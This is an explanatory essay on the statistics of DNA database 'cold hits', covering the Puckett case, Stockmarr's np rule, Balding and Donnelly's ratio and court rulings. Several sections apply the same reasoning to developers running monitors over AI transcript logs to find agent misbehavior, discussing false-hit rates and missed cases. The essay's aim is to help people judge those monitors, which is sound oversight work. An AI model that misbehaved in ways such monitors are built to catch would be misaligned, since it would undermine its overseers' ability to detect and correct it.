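Anders Stockmarr, a biostatistician at the University of Copenhagen, reached the same discount in 1999 with a different argument. Most statisticians would weigh the match in Puckett's case by comparing two claims, that Puckett is the source and that someone else is. *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) explains Stockmarr's objection that the first claim depends on the data. Before the search, nobody had any reason to single out Puckett. If a different man had matched, the prosecution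 would have made the same claim about him and supported it with the same figure of 1 in 1.1 million.

Stockmarr instead compared two claims that the police could have written down before the search:

- The source is in the database.
- The source is not in the database.

Once the search has found exactly one match, it has ruled out everyone else in the database, so the first claim is equivalent to the claim that the matching person is the source.

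The likelihood ratio for these claims is the probability of the search result if the source is in the database, divided by its probability if the source is not. The search result is that Puckett matches and the other n − 1 people in the database do not. Assume that the laboratory makes no errors, that innocent people match independently with probability p, and that before the search everyone in the database is equally likely to be the source.

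If the source is in the database, there is a 1/n chance that it is Puckett. He then certainly matches, and the chance that none of the others do is (1 − p)^(n−1). If the source is someone else in the database, that person would match, so Puckett could not be the only match. The probability of the result is therefore:

(1/n) × (1 − p)^(n−1)

If the source is not in the database, Puckett matches by coincidence with probability p, and again none of the others match. The probability of the result is:

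p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

Dividing the first by the second cancels the long factor and leaves:

likelihood ratio = 1/(np)

The n comes from assuming that everyone in the database was equally likely to be the source before the search. If the source is in the database, he could be any of n people, but the search would be expected to match Puckett alone only if the source is Puckett. If the police had reason before the search to think Puckett ten times as likely to be the source as the average person in the database, his share of the probability would be 10/n and the ratio would be ten times as large.

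When the police test only one suspect, n is one and the ratio is 1/p, as for any clean DNA match. When n is 338,000 and p is 1 in 1.1 million, the ratio falls from 1.1 million to about 3.3. Critics of the np rule accept the algebra but reply that a trial is about the defendant rather than the database.

### What the one-in-three figure means

In Puckett's case, np is 338,000 divided by 1.1 million, or about 0.31, which his lawyers rounded to one in three. If the real attacker was not in the database, the search should have produced 0.31 coincidental matches on average, and the chance of at least one was about 26%.

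Neither the 31% nor the 26% is the chance that Puckett was innocent, because both figures assume that the attacker was not in the database, which is the point in dispute. Washington Monthly calls one in three "the actual chance of a false match" in his case, a phrase that is easy to misread as the chance that he was innocent. That misreading is the same mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy, but in the defendant's favor.

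To get from np to a probability of innocence, a juror would also need to know how likely the attacker was to be in the database in the first place. Multiplying those prior odds by Stockmarr's ratio gives very different answers:

| Chance before the search that the attacker was in the database | Chance after the search that Puckett was not the source |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 90% | 3% |

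np is 0.31 in all three rows. The table also leaves out the other evidence, such as the 1977 crimes, and assumes the laboratory read a badly degraded sample correctly.

Humes writes that both figures in the case are accurate but measure different things. The 1 in 1.1 million is how rare the profile is, and the one in three is the probability that a search of that size would find it by chance. He also quotes a letter that 25 leading statisticians sent to the California Supreme Court after an earlier case. The statisticians disagreed about how much a database search changes the risk of a false match, but agreed that courts must take the search into account.

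### Expected false hits in a log search

A developer can apply the same reasoning to AI logs by multiplying the number of transcripts, n, by the false positive rate of the whole pipeline, f. The product, nf, is the expected number of false hits and corresponds to np in a DNA database search.

In the earlier search of 10 million transcripts, the two stages together passed 0.05% of innocent transcripts, so nf was 5,000, and the fact that the search produced a hit was no sign that the log contained misbehavior. The total number of hits would not reveal the seven true cases that got through either, because the number of false alarms can easily vary by 140 in either direction, even if they are independent.

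A much stricter pipeline might pass only one innocent transcript in 100 million. In the same log, it would produce 0.1 false hits on average, and an innocent log would produce a hit only about 10% of the time. A single hit from this search therefore deserves serious attention. If the pipeline never misses a true case, Stockmarr's ratio is 1/(nf), or 10, in favor of the log containing one true case rather than none.

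The count must include every transcript the developer searched. The National Academies say the same about police who search several databases until they find a match: n should be the number of profiles they actually compared. A developer who runs the strict pipeline on 10 million new transcripts every month should expect one false hit every ten months. If the first hit comes in the tenth month, a report that mentions only that month would make the hit look ten times as surprising as it is.

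The weak point in this calculation is the false-hit rate, f. A developer who tested the strict pipeline on a million innocent transcripts would probably see no false hits, and could not tell a rate of one in 100 million from one in 10 million. In this search, the first rate would produce an expected 0.1 false hits and the second would produce one. Multiplying the rates of each stage gives a more precise figure, but only if the stages err independently. The 1992 committee preferred new loci to a numerical correction for much the same reason. For a log, the equivalent of a new locus is evidence that the monitor never read, such as a server's record of which files the agent changed.

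## Judging a match by its own likelihood ratio

Many statisticians think both committees were wrong and that a cold hit deserves no discount. Balding and Donnelly (1996) argue in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search* that when exactly one person in a database matches, the DNA evidence against him is slightly stronger than if the police had suspected him first and tested nobody else. The search has ruled out everyone else in the database, so fewer people remain who could be the source.

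Stockmarr asks whether the source is in the database. Balding and Donnelly ask whether this suspect is the source, since that is what a jury has to decide. They also count the full search result as evidence, including the fact that no one else in the database matches.

### Deriving the ratio

Suppose N people could be the source, each equally likely before the search. The database holds n of them, and only the suspect matches. As in Stockmarr's derivation, assume the laboratory makes no errors and innocent people match independently with probability p.

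If the suspect is the source, he certainly matches, and the chance that none of the others do is:

(1 − p)^(n−1)

If the suspect is not the source, the source is one of the other N − 1 people. Of these, n − 1 are in the database and N − n are outside it. A source in the database would have matched, so the suspect could not have been the only match. The source must therefore be outside the database, which has a probability of (N − n)/(N − 1). The suspect must also match by coincidence, and the others must fail to match. The probability of the result is:

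(N − n)/(N − 1) × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

Dividing the first probability by the second gives:

likelihood ratio = (N − 1)/((N − n)p)

When the police test only one person, n is one and the ratio is 1/p, as usual. Each extra person they test makes N − n smaller, which raises the ratio above 1/p.

In the course notes *Evaluating DNA evidence*, Balding (2016) imagines an island with 101 inhabitants, all equally suspect, where one person in 100 has the culprit's trait. The table shows what happens if the police search some of the islanders and find exactly one with the trait.

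| Islanders searched (n) | Likelihood ratio for the person who matches | Chance that he is the source | Ratio under the np rule, 1/(np) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 51 | 200 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 91 | 1,000 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 101 | infinite | 100% | 0.99 |

With one person tested, the police should expect about one other islander to have the trait, so the chance is 50%. After they have cleared 50 people, they should expect only half a person with the trait among the 50 they have not searched, so the chance rises to 67%. In the last row they have cleared everyone else, yet the np rule still gives a ratio just below one, which would make the match faint evidence in the man's favor.

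In real cases the increase is usually small. Suppose about 9 million men in California were equally likely to have killed Diana Sylvester, and that they included all 338,000 people in the database. The likelihood ratio for Puckett is then about 1.14 million instead of 1.1 million, a rise of 4%.

The rise is larger if convicted offenders were likelier sources to begin with. Donnelly and Friedman let m be the number of times likelier each person in the database was than each person outside it. In the notation used here, their ratio is:

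(1/p) × (1 + m(n − 1)/(N − n))

This is the same as the formula above when m is 1. If m is 10, Puckett's ratio rises by 39%, to about 1.5 million, because the people cleared by the search accounted for more of the suspicion.

Balding and Donnelly mention another small effect. Every person who fails to match is a little more evidence that the profile is rare. They suggest that experts ignore both effects and report the ordinary 1/p, which slightly favors the defendant.

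### Where the np rule gives strange answers

Balding and Donnelly imagine a database of everyone on Earth. If exactly one person matches, he must be the source. But the reasoning behind the np rule would make this match worthless, because a search of everyone was certain to find one. The 1996 committee agreed that a search of the whole population would be conclusive, and wrote that the analysis must allow for a database that covers much of the population. Donnelly and Friedman object that the committee never explained how to do this, and could not have done so without undermining its own argument.

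Stockmarr has a partial defense. If everyone is on file, nobody needs evidence that the source is in the database, so a low ratio for that claim doesn't matter. But a juror who hears only the low ratio will think the match is weak.

The problem can arise even when the database doesn't cover the whole world. Balding (2010), in *Interpretation of DNA Evidence*, gives an example with 1,000,001 possible culprits, a million of them in the database. Only the suspect matches, so the only other possible source is the one person outside the database. If that person is the source, the suspect matched by a one-in-a-million coincidence, so the odds that the suspect is the source are a million to 1. But if p is one in a million, np is one, and judged by np the match seems to show nothing.

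Balding and Donnelly also compare two cases in which the same evidence is found in opposite orders. In one, a shaky eyewitness identifies a man, and a DNA test then shows that he matches. In the other, a database trawl finds the man, and the police then find the eyewitness. Both juries hear the same evidence, so it is hard to see why they should reach different conclusions.

Under Bayes' rule the two cases should give the same posterior odds, because multiplication gives the same answer in any order. If the prior odds are 1 to a million, the eyewitness's ratio is 10 and the DNA ratio is a million, the posterior odds are 10 to 1 in both cases. If an expert in the second case divided the DNA ratio by 338,000, a juror who started from the same prior odds would end up at about 1 to 34,000.

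I find only one gap in this argument, and it concerns the eyewitness.

Donnelly and Friedman point out that a witness who learns of the DNA match may become more confident, and that police who have a match may build a case around it. This is a reason to discount the eyewitness's testimony, but the DNA match is as strong as before.

Balding and Donnelly give another example, about a "cunning defence lawyer". The police suspect a man for good reasons, and his DNA matches, with p again 1 in 1.1 million. His lawyer demands a search of a database of 338,000 other people. If someone else matches, the client benefits. If nobody does, the lawyer invokes the np rule and argues that the likelihood ratio has fallen from 1.1 million to about 3, even though the search has cleared 338,000 alternative suspects.

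This example refutes a rule that always multiplies by n, but not Stockmarr's more general formula, which gives a larger ratio for someone the police already suspected. The ratio stays close to 1/p if nearly all the suspicion in the database fell on him. A supporter of the np rule could also apply it only when the search itself identified the suspect. Donnelly and Friedman reply that suspicion comes in degrees. A court would have to pick a cutoff, and a slight difference in how much the police suspected someone could change the reported ratio by a factor of 338,000.

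They add a case in which the police have no suspect, pick one profile at random from the database and find that it matches. The np rule gives no discount, because the police have made only one comparison. If the police then search the rest of the database and find no other match, the rule requires a huge discount, although they have learned only that the other people in the database are not the source.

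### One defendant and many comparisons

Balding and Donnelly mainly object that a court tries one person, and the people in the database "are not collectively on trial". Stockmarr answers that nobody would have named Puckett before the search. Donnelly and Friedman respond that Puckett was already a suspect in the limited sense that everyone was. His prior odds were extremely low but not zero, and those low odds fully account for the lack of suspicion. Lowering the likelihood ratio as well would count the same weakness twice.

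Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, shows that the police could write down every claim in advance. With n people in the database, there are n + 1 claims, one naming each person as the source and one that the source is someone outside the database. A single match leaves only two, that the suspect is the source and that someone outside the database is. The search result is 1/p times as probable under the first claim as under the second, so Pawitan concludes that the match is exactly as strong as it would be without a search. Balding and Donnelly get a slightly higher figure because they compare the suspect with everyone else, including the people the search cleared.

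Pawitan also objects to the higher figure because the formula would give a ratio of 1/p even if the database contained only newborn babies, in which case any match would have to be false. This objection is weak, because a baby's prior odds of being the source are zero, and multiplying them by any ratio still gives zero.

His explanation of why people expect a discount is more persuasive. If a magician sets a card aside before you name the ten of diamonds, and it turns out to be that card, you will be amazed. If he looks through the deck for it after you name it, you will not be. But the trick tests the magician. Someone who only wants to know which card is the ten of diamonds can find out by looking through the deck.

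The 1992 committee's worry about "trying out many hypotheses" comes from significance testing. A researcher who runs many tests usually sets a limit on the overall chance of a false alarm and divides it among the tests. Balding and Donnelly doubt that a court should do this, because it is deciding about the defendant, not the people the police have eliminated. Significance tests also suit juries badly for other reasons. Balding points out in his course notes that they offer no way to combine a DNA match with an alibi, and Donnelly and Friedman add that a scientist can wait for more data, but a jury must decide on the evidence it has.

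In his 2010 talk, Balding gives what may be the best reason to reject the 1996 committee's coin analogy, which is that "we know in advance that one of the hypotheses is true". Somebody left the DNA, whereas every coin in the committee's example may be fair, so a run of 20 heads may just be luck. Donnelly and Friedman change the example by dropping a coin known to be biased into a piggy bank and testing a handful of the coins.

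Now suppose the bank holds 1,000 coins and the biased one always lands heads. You toss 100 of them 20 times each, and only one lands heads every time. The odds that this coin is the biased one are about 1,165 to 1. If you had tested that coin alone, the odds would have been about 1,050 to 1, so testing the others made the evidence slightly stronger.

AI logs are more like the committee's coins than the piggy bank. A log may contain no misbehavior or many cases of it, so clearing one transcript does not make another more suspicious. A developer therefore cannot rely on the small increase that Balding and Donnelly derive for DNA.

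Balding (2002) replied to Stockmarr in *The DNA database search controversy*, published in the same journal as Stockmarr's derivation. He wrote that Stockmarr and the 1996 committee were both wrong, that many statisticians in the field disagreed with them, and that the two approaches lead to dramatically different assessments of the evidence. In Puckett's case, the likelihood ratio is about 3.3 under Stockmarr's approach and 1.14 million under Balding and Donnelly's.

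### A strong match in a weak case

Balding and Donnelly concede that a suspect found through a database may well be less likely to be guilty. The DNA evidence is no weaker, but there may be no other evidence against him.

In Puckett's case, about eight of the 9 million men should be outside the database and share the attacker's profile by coincidence. If all 9 million were equally likely to be the source before the search, the chance that Puckett was the source is only about 11%, despite a likelihood ratio of more than a million. His earlier crimes raise that figure, and the lack of any matching fingerprints lowers it. If other evidence had put the odds that he was the source at 1 to 100, the same DNA match would have raised them to about 11,000 to 1.

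Even slight prior suspicion of a suspect strengthens a case more than clearing other people does. With the numbers from Puckett's case, Donnelly and Friedman's calculation makes the overall case against a suspect tested alone stronger than one based on a database trawl if he was, before the test, just 4% more likely than the average man to be the source of the DNA.

Sometimes the other evidence suggests that the suspect is innocent. Donnelly and Friedman's textbook example is the English rape case *Regina v. Adams*, in which the DNA match was almost the only evidence against the defendant. The victim did not pick him out of a lineup. She had described a man in his early twenties and thought Adams looked to be in his forties. Adams's girlfriend testified that he had spent the night with her.

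Donnelly and Friedman would leave such weaknesses for the defense to argue, without changing the DNA figure. They would let the expert report p and perhaps add that none of the other profiles on file matched, although mentioning the other profiles might suggest to the jury that the defendant had a criminal record. Their approach depends on jurors noticing how little other evidence there is, which is harder when nobody tells them about the search, as in Puckett's trial.

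The mathematics is also hard to explain to a jury. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* acknowledges this, although it calls the argument for the stronger case logically compelling.

### Laboratory error and monitor error

Balding and Donnelly's derivation leaves out false matches caused by laboratory error, which they say courts must address in practice. Balding explains in his course notes that the probability of such an error adds to p, the probability of a coincidence. If e is the chance of an error that would make this particular innocent person appear to match, the likelihood ratio is roughly 1/(p + e). When p is one in a billion and e is one in 100,000, the ratio is about 100,000. Testing more loci to make p a thousand times smaller would barely change the ratio.

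Donnelly and Friedman use a lottery to show why only mistakes that would implicate this particular person count. Suppose a million people hold tickets and the announcer reads out a wrong number one time in 1,000. A mistake is far more likely than your ticket winning, but it would usually produce someone else's number. If the announcer reads out yours, the odds that you have won are about 999 to 1. Donnelly and Friedman also expect laboratory error to cause fewer false matches in trawls than in many other cases, because technicians profile the crime sample and the suspect's sample at different times, and often in different laboratories.

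Developers cannot ignore error, because nearly all of a monitor's false alarms are errors of judgment. The lottery comparison does not help them either, because a monitor can wrongly flag thousands of transcripts in one search. A monitor also misses true cases, so the lack of a flag does not clear a transcript the way a different DNA profile clears a person. Balding and Donnelly note that such false exclusions reduce the benefit of a search even for DNA.

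Balding and Donnelly's reasoning implies that the developer in the earlier example should not divide the pipeline's likelihood ratio of 1,440 by the number of transcripts searched. But even undivided, that ratio is far too small to overcome prior odds of 1 to a million.

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, makes a similar distinction between DNA searches, where false matches are so rare that a larger database hardly weakens a match as evidence, and mass surveillance, where coincidental matches far outnumber true cases. Searching 22 million profiles with p at one in a billion should produce about 0.02 coincidental matches, compared with thousands of false alarms in the AI log.

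## How far the forensic dispute was resolved

For John Puckett, Stockmarr's likelihood ratio is about 3.3, and Balding and Donnelly's is more than a million. Both lead to the same probability that Puckett was the source, because they are multiplied by different prior odds. Statisticians now rarely dispute this, but they still disagree about which number an expert should give a jury.

### The same posterior odds

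Suppose again that N people could be the source, each equally likely before the search. The database holds n of them, and exactly one matches.

Stockmarr's claim is that the source is in the database. Its prior odds are n to N − n, and multiplying them by his ratio gives:

n/(N − n) × 1/(np) = 1/((N − n)p)

Balding and Donnelly's claim is that this suspect is the source. Its prior odds are 1 to N − 1, and multiplying them by their ratio gives:

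1/(N − 1) × (N − 1)/((N − n)p) = 1/((N − n)p)

The quantity (N − n)p is the expected number of people outside the database who would match by coincidence. If that number is 2, the odds that the suspect is the source are 1 to 2.

Suppose that 2 million men could have killed Diana Sylvester. About 1.66 million of them are outside the database, and on average 1.5 of those should share the attacker's profile. The odds that Puckett was the source are then 0.66 to 1, a probability of about 40%. Both methods give about the same odds. Stockmarr's multiplies prior odds of about 0.2 by 3.3, and Balding and Donnelly's multiplies prior odds of 1 to 2 million by 1.3 million.

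| Possible sources (N) | Chance before the search that the source was in the database | Stockmarr's ratio | Balding and Donnelly's ratio | Chance after the search that Puckett was the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 68% | 3.3 | 3.4 million | 87% |
| 1 million | 34% | 3.3 | 1.7 million | 62% |
| 2 million | 17% | 3.3 | 1.3 million | 40% |
| 9 million | 4% | 3.3 | 1.1 million | 11% |

Neither ratio shows how much the probability depends on N. Across the rows, the probability ranges from 11% to 87%, while Stockmarr's ratio stays the same and Balding and Donnelly's only triples. A DNA analyst has no special knowledge of N, which depends on who could have been in San Francisco that night.

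Other evidence can matter just as much. Suppose Puckett's earlier crimes made him 20 times as likely as any other man to be the attacker. With N at 2 million, the odds rise from 0.66 to about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%. Balding and Donnelly's route and Stockmarr's still agree on this result. On Balding and Donnelly's route, the evidence raises the prior odds twentyfold. On Stockmarr's, the prior odds hardly change, because one man adds little to the suspicion attached to a database of 338,000, but the ratio rises from 3.3 to 65 as Puckett now accounts for a larger share of that suspicion.

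Both ratios give odds of guilt of 0.66 to 1 when paired with the right prior odds, but pairing either with the wrong prior odds gives a very different answer. A juror who starts from a 1 in 2 million chance that Puckett is guilty and hears the ratio 3.3 will end up at about 1 to 600,000, and will be nearly certain that he is innocent. A juror who starts from the 17% chance that the source was in the database and hears the ratio 1.1 million will end up at more than 200,000 to 1 for guilt.

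### Claims chosen after seeing the data

Stockmarr had objected that nobody could have named Puckett before the search. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (Meester and Sjerps, 2003) approaches this objection through a similar puzzle, the two-stain problem. Two offenders each leave a stain at a crime scene, and a suspect's profile matches one of the stains.

Suppose one innocent person in 1,000 has the matching profile. An expert could consider the claim that the suspect left one of the two stains, which can be stated before the test. If he did, there is a 1 in 2 chance that his is the stain with this profile, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/1,000, or 500. The expert could instead wait for the result and consider the claim that the suspect left the matching stain. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000 compared with the claim that he left neither.

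If the prior odds that the suspect was one of the offenders were 1 to 100, the prior odds that he left this particular stain were only 1 to 200. Both calculations give posterior odds of 5 to 1, so the doubled likelihood ratio does not mean that the evidence is twice as strong. Meester and Sjerps conclude that likelihood ratios raise fundamental difficulties here, which statisticians can avoid by concentrating on the posterior odds.

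A card example from Pawitan helps explain why a ratio for a claim chosen afterwards can sound so impressive. You draw one card from a deck you have not seen, and it is the ten of diamonds. A deck made up only of tens of diamonds makes this draw 52 times as probable as an ordinary deck does. Pawitan points out that the ratio is 52 whether you thought of that strange deck before or after the draw.

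But a rigged deck could consist of 52 copies of any card. If you had no reason to expect one such deck more than another, only 1/52 of your initial suspicion belonged to the deck of tens. Multiplying that share by 52 gives your initial suspicion again, so the draw doesn't change how likely the deck is to be rigged. You learn only which card it contains if it is. Similarly, the ratio of 1.1 million for Puckett is correct, but it multiplies his initial share of suspicion, which was only 1/338,000 of the suspicion attached to the database.

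This answers Stockmarr's objection without making his ratio wrong. A claim may depend on the data as long as its prior odds are the odds it had before the data came in. Storvik and Egeland report a related reply by the statistician Philip Dawid, who thought it made no sense to use the ratio for "the source is in the database" to evaluate "Puckett is the source", because the two claims are equivalent after the search but not before it.

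### How often a lone match is wrong

The two sides also seemed to belong to different schools of statistics. Frequentists, who ask how often a procedure would go wrong over many uses, usually supported a discount, while Bayesians, who calculate the probability of a claim from prior odds and evidence, usually opposed one. Storvik and Egeland showed that a frequentist can reach the Bayesian answer by counting errors only in the cases that go to trial.

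Imagine 1,000 searches like the one in Puckett's case, with 2 million possible sources each time, after which the police charge anyone who is the only match. On average:

- 124 searches find the true source and nobody else.
- 188 searches find one innocent person and nobody else.
- 688 searches find no match or more than one.

The police charge the wrong person in 188 of the 1,000 searches, or 19%. The product np approximates this kind of error rate, but poorly here (it is 31%), because the database holds a sizable share of the possible sources and np is not small. But only 312 searches lead to a trial, and the defendant is not the source in 188 of those, or 60%. This matches the Bayesian calculation, which gave Puckett a 40% chance of being the source.

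Storvik and Egeland argue that the second error rate is more reasonable. A low rate across all searches may only mean that few searches lead to a charge, which does not reassure a defendant who has been charged. They also point out that the first rate is always lower than the second, so counting errors over all searches makes a match look more reliable. The National Research Council and Stockmarr had wanted the opposite. Storvik and Egeland conclude that courts should not use np as a measure of evidence.

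They acknowledge that their calculation isn't purely frequentist. To count the wrongful charges, they had to assume how often the source is in the database. This assumed frequency is a prior probability, and it depends on N, as the Bayesian answer does.

In *Average Probability That a "Cold Hit" in a DNA Database Search Results*, Song, Patil and colleagues (2009) calculated a similar error rate for cold hits in general. They found that if everyone in the population is equally likely to be the source, the average chance of naming the wrong person is about (N − n) times the average match probability, which is the chance that two people in the population have the same profile.

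The chance that someone outside the database shares the profile is about twice the chance that the suspect is not the source. If such a person exists, that person and the suspect are about equally likely to be the source, and whichever one is not matches by coincidence.

Two unrelated people match at all 13 loci of a full modern profile about once in 580 trillion comparisons, based on Brenner's average of one match in 13.66 per locus. With 300 million people outside the database, about one cold hit in 2 million would identify the wrong person. Laboratory mistakes and close relatives would then be much bigger worries than coincidence. The formula (N − n)p does not work for a profile as poor as the one in Puckett's case, where it gives 1.5, which is too large to be a probability.

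Song and colleagues' result depends on the loci being independent, so that analysts can multiply their probabilities. Kaye describes a check of this assumption in New Zealand, where researchers compared all 10,907 six-locus profiles in the national database with one another. Theory predicted about one match between unrelated people in the roughly 59 million comparisons, and the researchers found ten matches in total. Eight were between twins or brothers, one came from a man who had given a second sample under another name, and one was apparently a coincidence. The prediction was accurate for unrelated people, but someone who ignored family ties would have expected about one match instead of ten.

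### Which ratio to report

Meester and Slooten (2020), in *DNA database matches*, say that the dispute is in principle mathematically resolved, because the posterior odds are unambiguous. They add that the mathematics does not determine which likelihood ratio an expert should report. They consider 1/p more natural in some searches and 1/(np) in others.

Their general solution needs only three probabilities: the random match probability, the prior probability that the source is in the database, and the prior probability that the matching person is the source. An earlier paper by the same two mathematicians, Slooten and Meester (2012), *Forensic Identification*, gives formulas that do not require everyone to be equally likely. If a is the prior probability for the matching person and d is the prior probability for the whole database, the posterior odds after a single match are:

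a/(p(1 − d))

This formula can include a rival suspect. The police's original lead suspect in the Sylvester case died in 1978, before any state had a DNA database. Suppose a juror gives him a 20% chance of being the attacker and divides the other 80% equally among 2 million men. The odds that Puckett was the attacker fall from 0.66 to 0.51, which lowers the probability from 40% to 34%. The drop is modest because, if the rival was the attacker, Puckett's match was still a one-in-a-million coincidence.

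Slooten and Meester also show that when everyone in a database is equally likely to be the source, Stockmarr's ratio for the whole database is the average of the ratios for the people in it. In Puckett's case, one man has a ratio of 1.1 million and the other 337,999 have a ratio of zero because they do not match, so the average is 3.3. A jury that hears this number learns how strongly the search result supports the claim that the source is someone in the database, not the claim that the source is the man who matched.

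The same issue arose when police began searching databases for relatives of an unknown offender. A US committee on partial matches recommended dividing the likelihood ratio for each possible relative by the size of the database, and following up only if the result was large enough. Slooten and Meester object that the result is not the likelihood ratio for being a relative. It could still be a sensible way to decide which leads detectives have time to follow.

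One practical test Meester and Slooten use for choosing a ratio is which one comes closer to the posterior odds, given the information in the case. This matters if jurors ignore prior odds and treat whatever ratio they hear as the odds of guilt. With 2 million possible sources and no other evidence, the correct odds for Puckett are 0.66. A juror who takes 3.3 as the odds is off by a factor of five, and one who takes 1.1 million is off by a factor of more than a million. But if other evidence had already made Puckett as likely as not to be the source, the correct odds would be at least 1.1 million, and 1/p would be a much better guide.

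This is the strongest argument for reporting 1/(np) in a pure trawl, but it assumes that jurors reason badly. A careful juror who starts with low odds because the police had no suspect, and then hears the figure 3.3, will count the same weakness twice, as Donnelly and Friedman warned.

The np figure also depends on who counts as being in the database. Many of the offenders on file when the police searched for Sylvester's killer may have been children in 1972, or not yet born. If half of those on file were too young, the relevant n is 169,000 and Stockmarr's ratio doubles to 6.5. The posterior probability falls only from 40% to 38% if the number of possible sources is still 2 million.

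Pawitan thinks neither side is completely right. He prefers a plain 1/p. He objects that Balding and Donnelly's ratio mixes the evidence from the search with prior information, because it depends on the prior chance that the source is outside the database. If that chance is 50%, their ratio is twice 1/p, which he finds unintuitive.

Keeping evidence and prior information apart is a good idea, but Pawitan then combines them in a misleading way. He multiplies 1/p by the prior ratio for the source being in the database rather than outside it, arguing that after a single match, the source being in the database is equivalent to the suspect being the source. He calls the result a total likelihood ratio and says that its prior part is not a probability. But anyone who reads the result as odds would put the odds that Puckett was the source at about 220,000, when the correct figure is 0.66, because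 the calculation gives him alone the prior probability shared by all 338,000 people in the database.

### What the courts decided

American courts first had to decide whether a jury could hear p after a trawl. In many states, judges admit a new scientific method only if scientists in the field generally accept it. Defense lawyers argued that statisticians did not agree about cold hits.

This argument succeeded at first against Raymond Jenkins. In June 1999, police in Washington, D.C., found Dennis Dolinger stabbed to death in his basement, along with blood that appeared to be his attacker's. They arrested a man who had used Dolinger's credit card, but his DNA did not match. Virginia then searched its database of 101,905 offenders at eight loci and found a match to Jenkins, who was listed under an alias. The FBI took a new sample from him, which matched at all 13 loci. It estimated that 1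 in 26 quintillion African Americans would have that profile.

The trial judge excluded the match because statisticians disagreed about how to express its significance. She would have allowed the 1992 committee's method, which in this case meant reporting only the five loci that Virginia had not searched. The government appealed.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals, in *US v. Jenkins* (2005), reversed her decision. It held that p, np and Balding and Donnelly's figure measure different things, and that nobody disputes how to calculate them. The rarity of the profile is p, and the chance that a search of this database would produce a match is np. Balding and Donnelly's figure, according to the court, is the chance that Jenkins is the source now that the search has eliminated everyone else. The experts disagreed only about which number was most relevant, which is a question for judges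 to decide.

The court was right that the formulas do not contradict one another, but it described the third incorrectly. Balding and Donnelly's figure is a likelihood ratio, which must be combined with prior odds to give the chance that Jenkins is the source. The court also wrote that the rarity of a profile "best expressed" the likelihood that a suspect is the source, which comes close to the prosecutor's fallacy. Neither mistake mattered much in this case, because p multiplied by the size of the Virginia database is still only about 1 in 255 trillion.

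In *People v. Nelson* (2008), the California Supreme Court followed the same reasoning. Someone had raped and killed Ollie George, a 19-year-old student, in Sacramento in 1976. A search of about 184,000 DNA profiles led to Dennis Nelson. Detectives had interviewed him soon after the murder because a witness had reported his car. His DNA matched at 15 loci, and the prosecution told the jury that at most one person in 930 sextillion would match by chance.

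The court held that p remains relevant after a trawl, because it helps the jury judge how likely it is that someone else left the DNA. It quoted a legal treatise's remark that "the database is not on trial". But a footnote allowed that np might also be relevant in a case with a large enough database and shorter odds. Puckett's case, with its ratio of 3.3, fits that description well.

In *People v. Turner* (2020), the same court suggested that np is not "germane" when p is extremely small but might be admissible when p is relatively high. Kaye finds it unclear why or how a judge should draw that line. One answer, based on the posterior odds, is that choosing between p and np will not change a sensible verdict when (N − n)p is tiny for any plausible N, so the choice matters only for partial or degraded profiles.

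Kaye agrees with the outcome of *Jenkins* and *Nelson* but not with the reasoning. In his earlier article, he argues that the courts avoided the scientific debate and that this leaves their opinions with no persuasive value. His criticism is convincing, because the statisticians were arguing about whether p is relevant or misleading after a trawl, and calling it a question of relevance does not avoid that argument. Kaye thinks the courts should have admitted p on the ground that the statistical case for it is stronger.

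### What juries hear

The 1992 committee wanted juries to hear p calculated only from new loci, but the 1996 committee recommended np instead. The FBI's DNA Advisory Board later read the 1996 advice as requiring both p and np, according to the Court of Appeals in *Jenkins*. In a 2025 guide for federal judges, Kaye reports that most journal articles see no mathematical need to adjust p to protect the defendant. Kaye quotes a 2021 statement by the statistician Marjan Sjerps, coauthor of the two-stain paper, that from a mathematical point of view the controversy "has been solved". But Kaye finds less agreement on when experts should present p, np or some combination.

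Accounts of what laboratories do also conflict. Government witnesses in *Jenkins* testified that most if not all US laboratories reported p along with either np or the size of the database. But AAFS (2010), an American Academy of Forensic Sciences conference abstract, says that laboratories had ignored both committees and continued to use p in cold-hit cases. Both accounts could be true if laboratories mention the search in their reports but give p as the main figure.

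Archived training material from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, gives prosecutors an argument for using p alone. On this argument, the cold hit is only grounds for taking a new sample from the suspect, and the laboratory then compares that one sample with the crime-scene DNA. The argument fails if the laboratory tests only the same loci again, because someone who matched by coincidence the first time will match again. Puckett's second test covered only the same loci, while Jenkins's added five.

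Oxford University Press's 2025 article on DNA databases also favors p. In its example, p is 1 in 100 million and the database holds a million people, so np is 1 in 100. The article argues that 1 in 100 is only the chance of getting a hit from the database, and that 1 in 100 million is more relevant to the suspect. Even so, it says that how to present these numbers to juries is still contentious, and that the choice could determine whether a defendant is convicted or acquitted.

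Prosecutors in *Jenkins* hesitated to volunteer np because mentioning an offender database would suggest to the jury that the defendant had a record. This argument did not persuade the court, because an expert using the 1992 method would also have had to mention the search. The concern mattered little in Puckett's trial, where three women had already testified about his earlier crimes.

How jurors interpret either number is much less certain than the mathematics. Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics* reports that Puckett's jurors considered 1 in 1.1 million the most credible and conservative figure, and called it pivotal to their verdict. Yet the prosecutor's own estimate of eight or nine matching men in California, taken alone, implied only an 11% or 12% chance that Puckett was the source.

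## Calculating what a flagged transcript shows

A bloodstain at a crime scene proves that somebody left it, but an AI log may contain no misbehavior, one case, or hundreds. Even a log with no misbehavior will produce hits if the monitor makes mistakes.

The closest forensic parallel is a hospital where unusually many patients die on one nurse's shifts. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society by Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), explains that investigators of such deaths must ask whether anyone killed the patients, as well as who did it. Gill says in Leiden University's *'In a normal murder case, you actually have a body'* (2023) that in most murder cases the victim has clearly been murdered.

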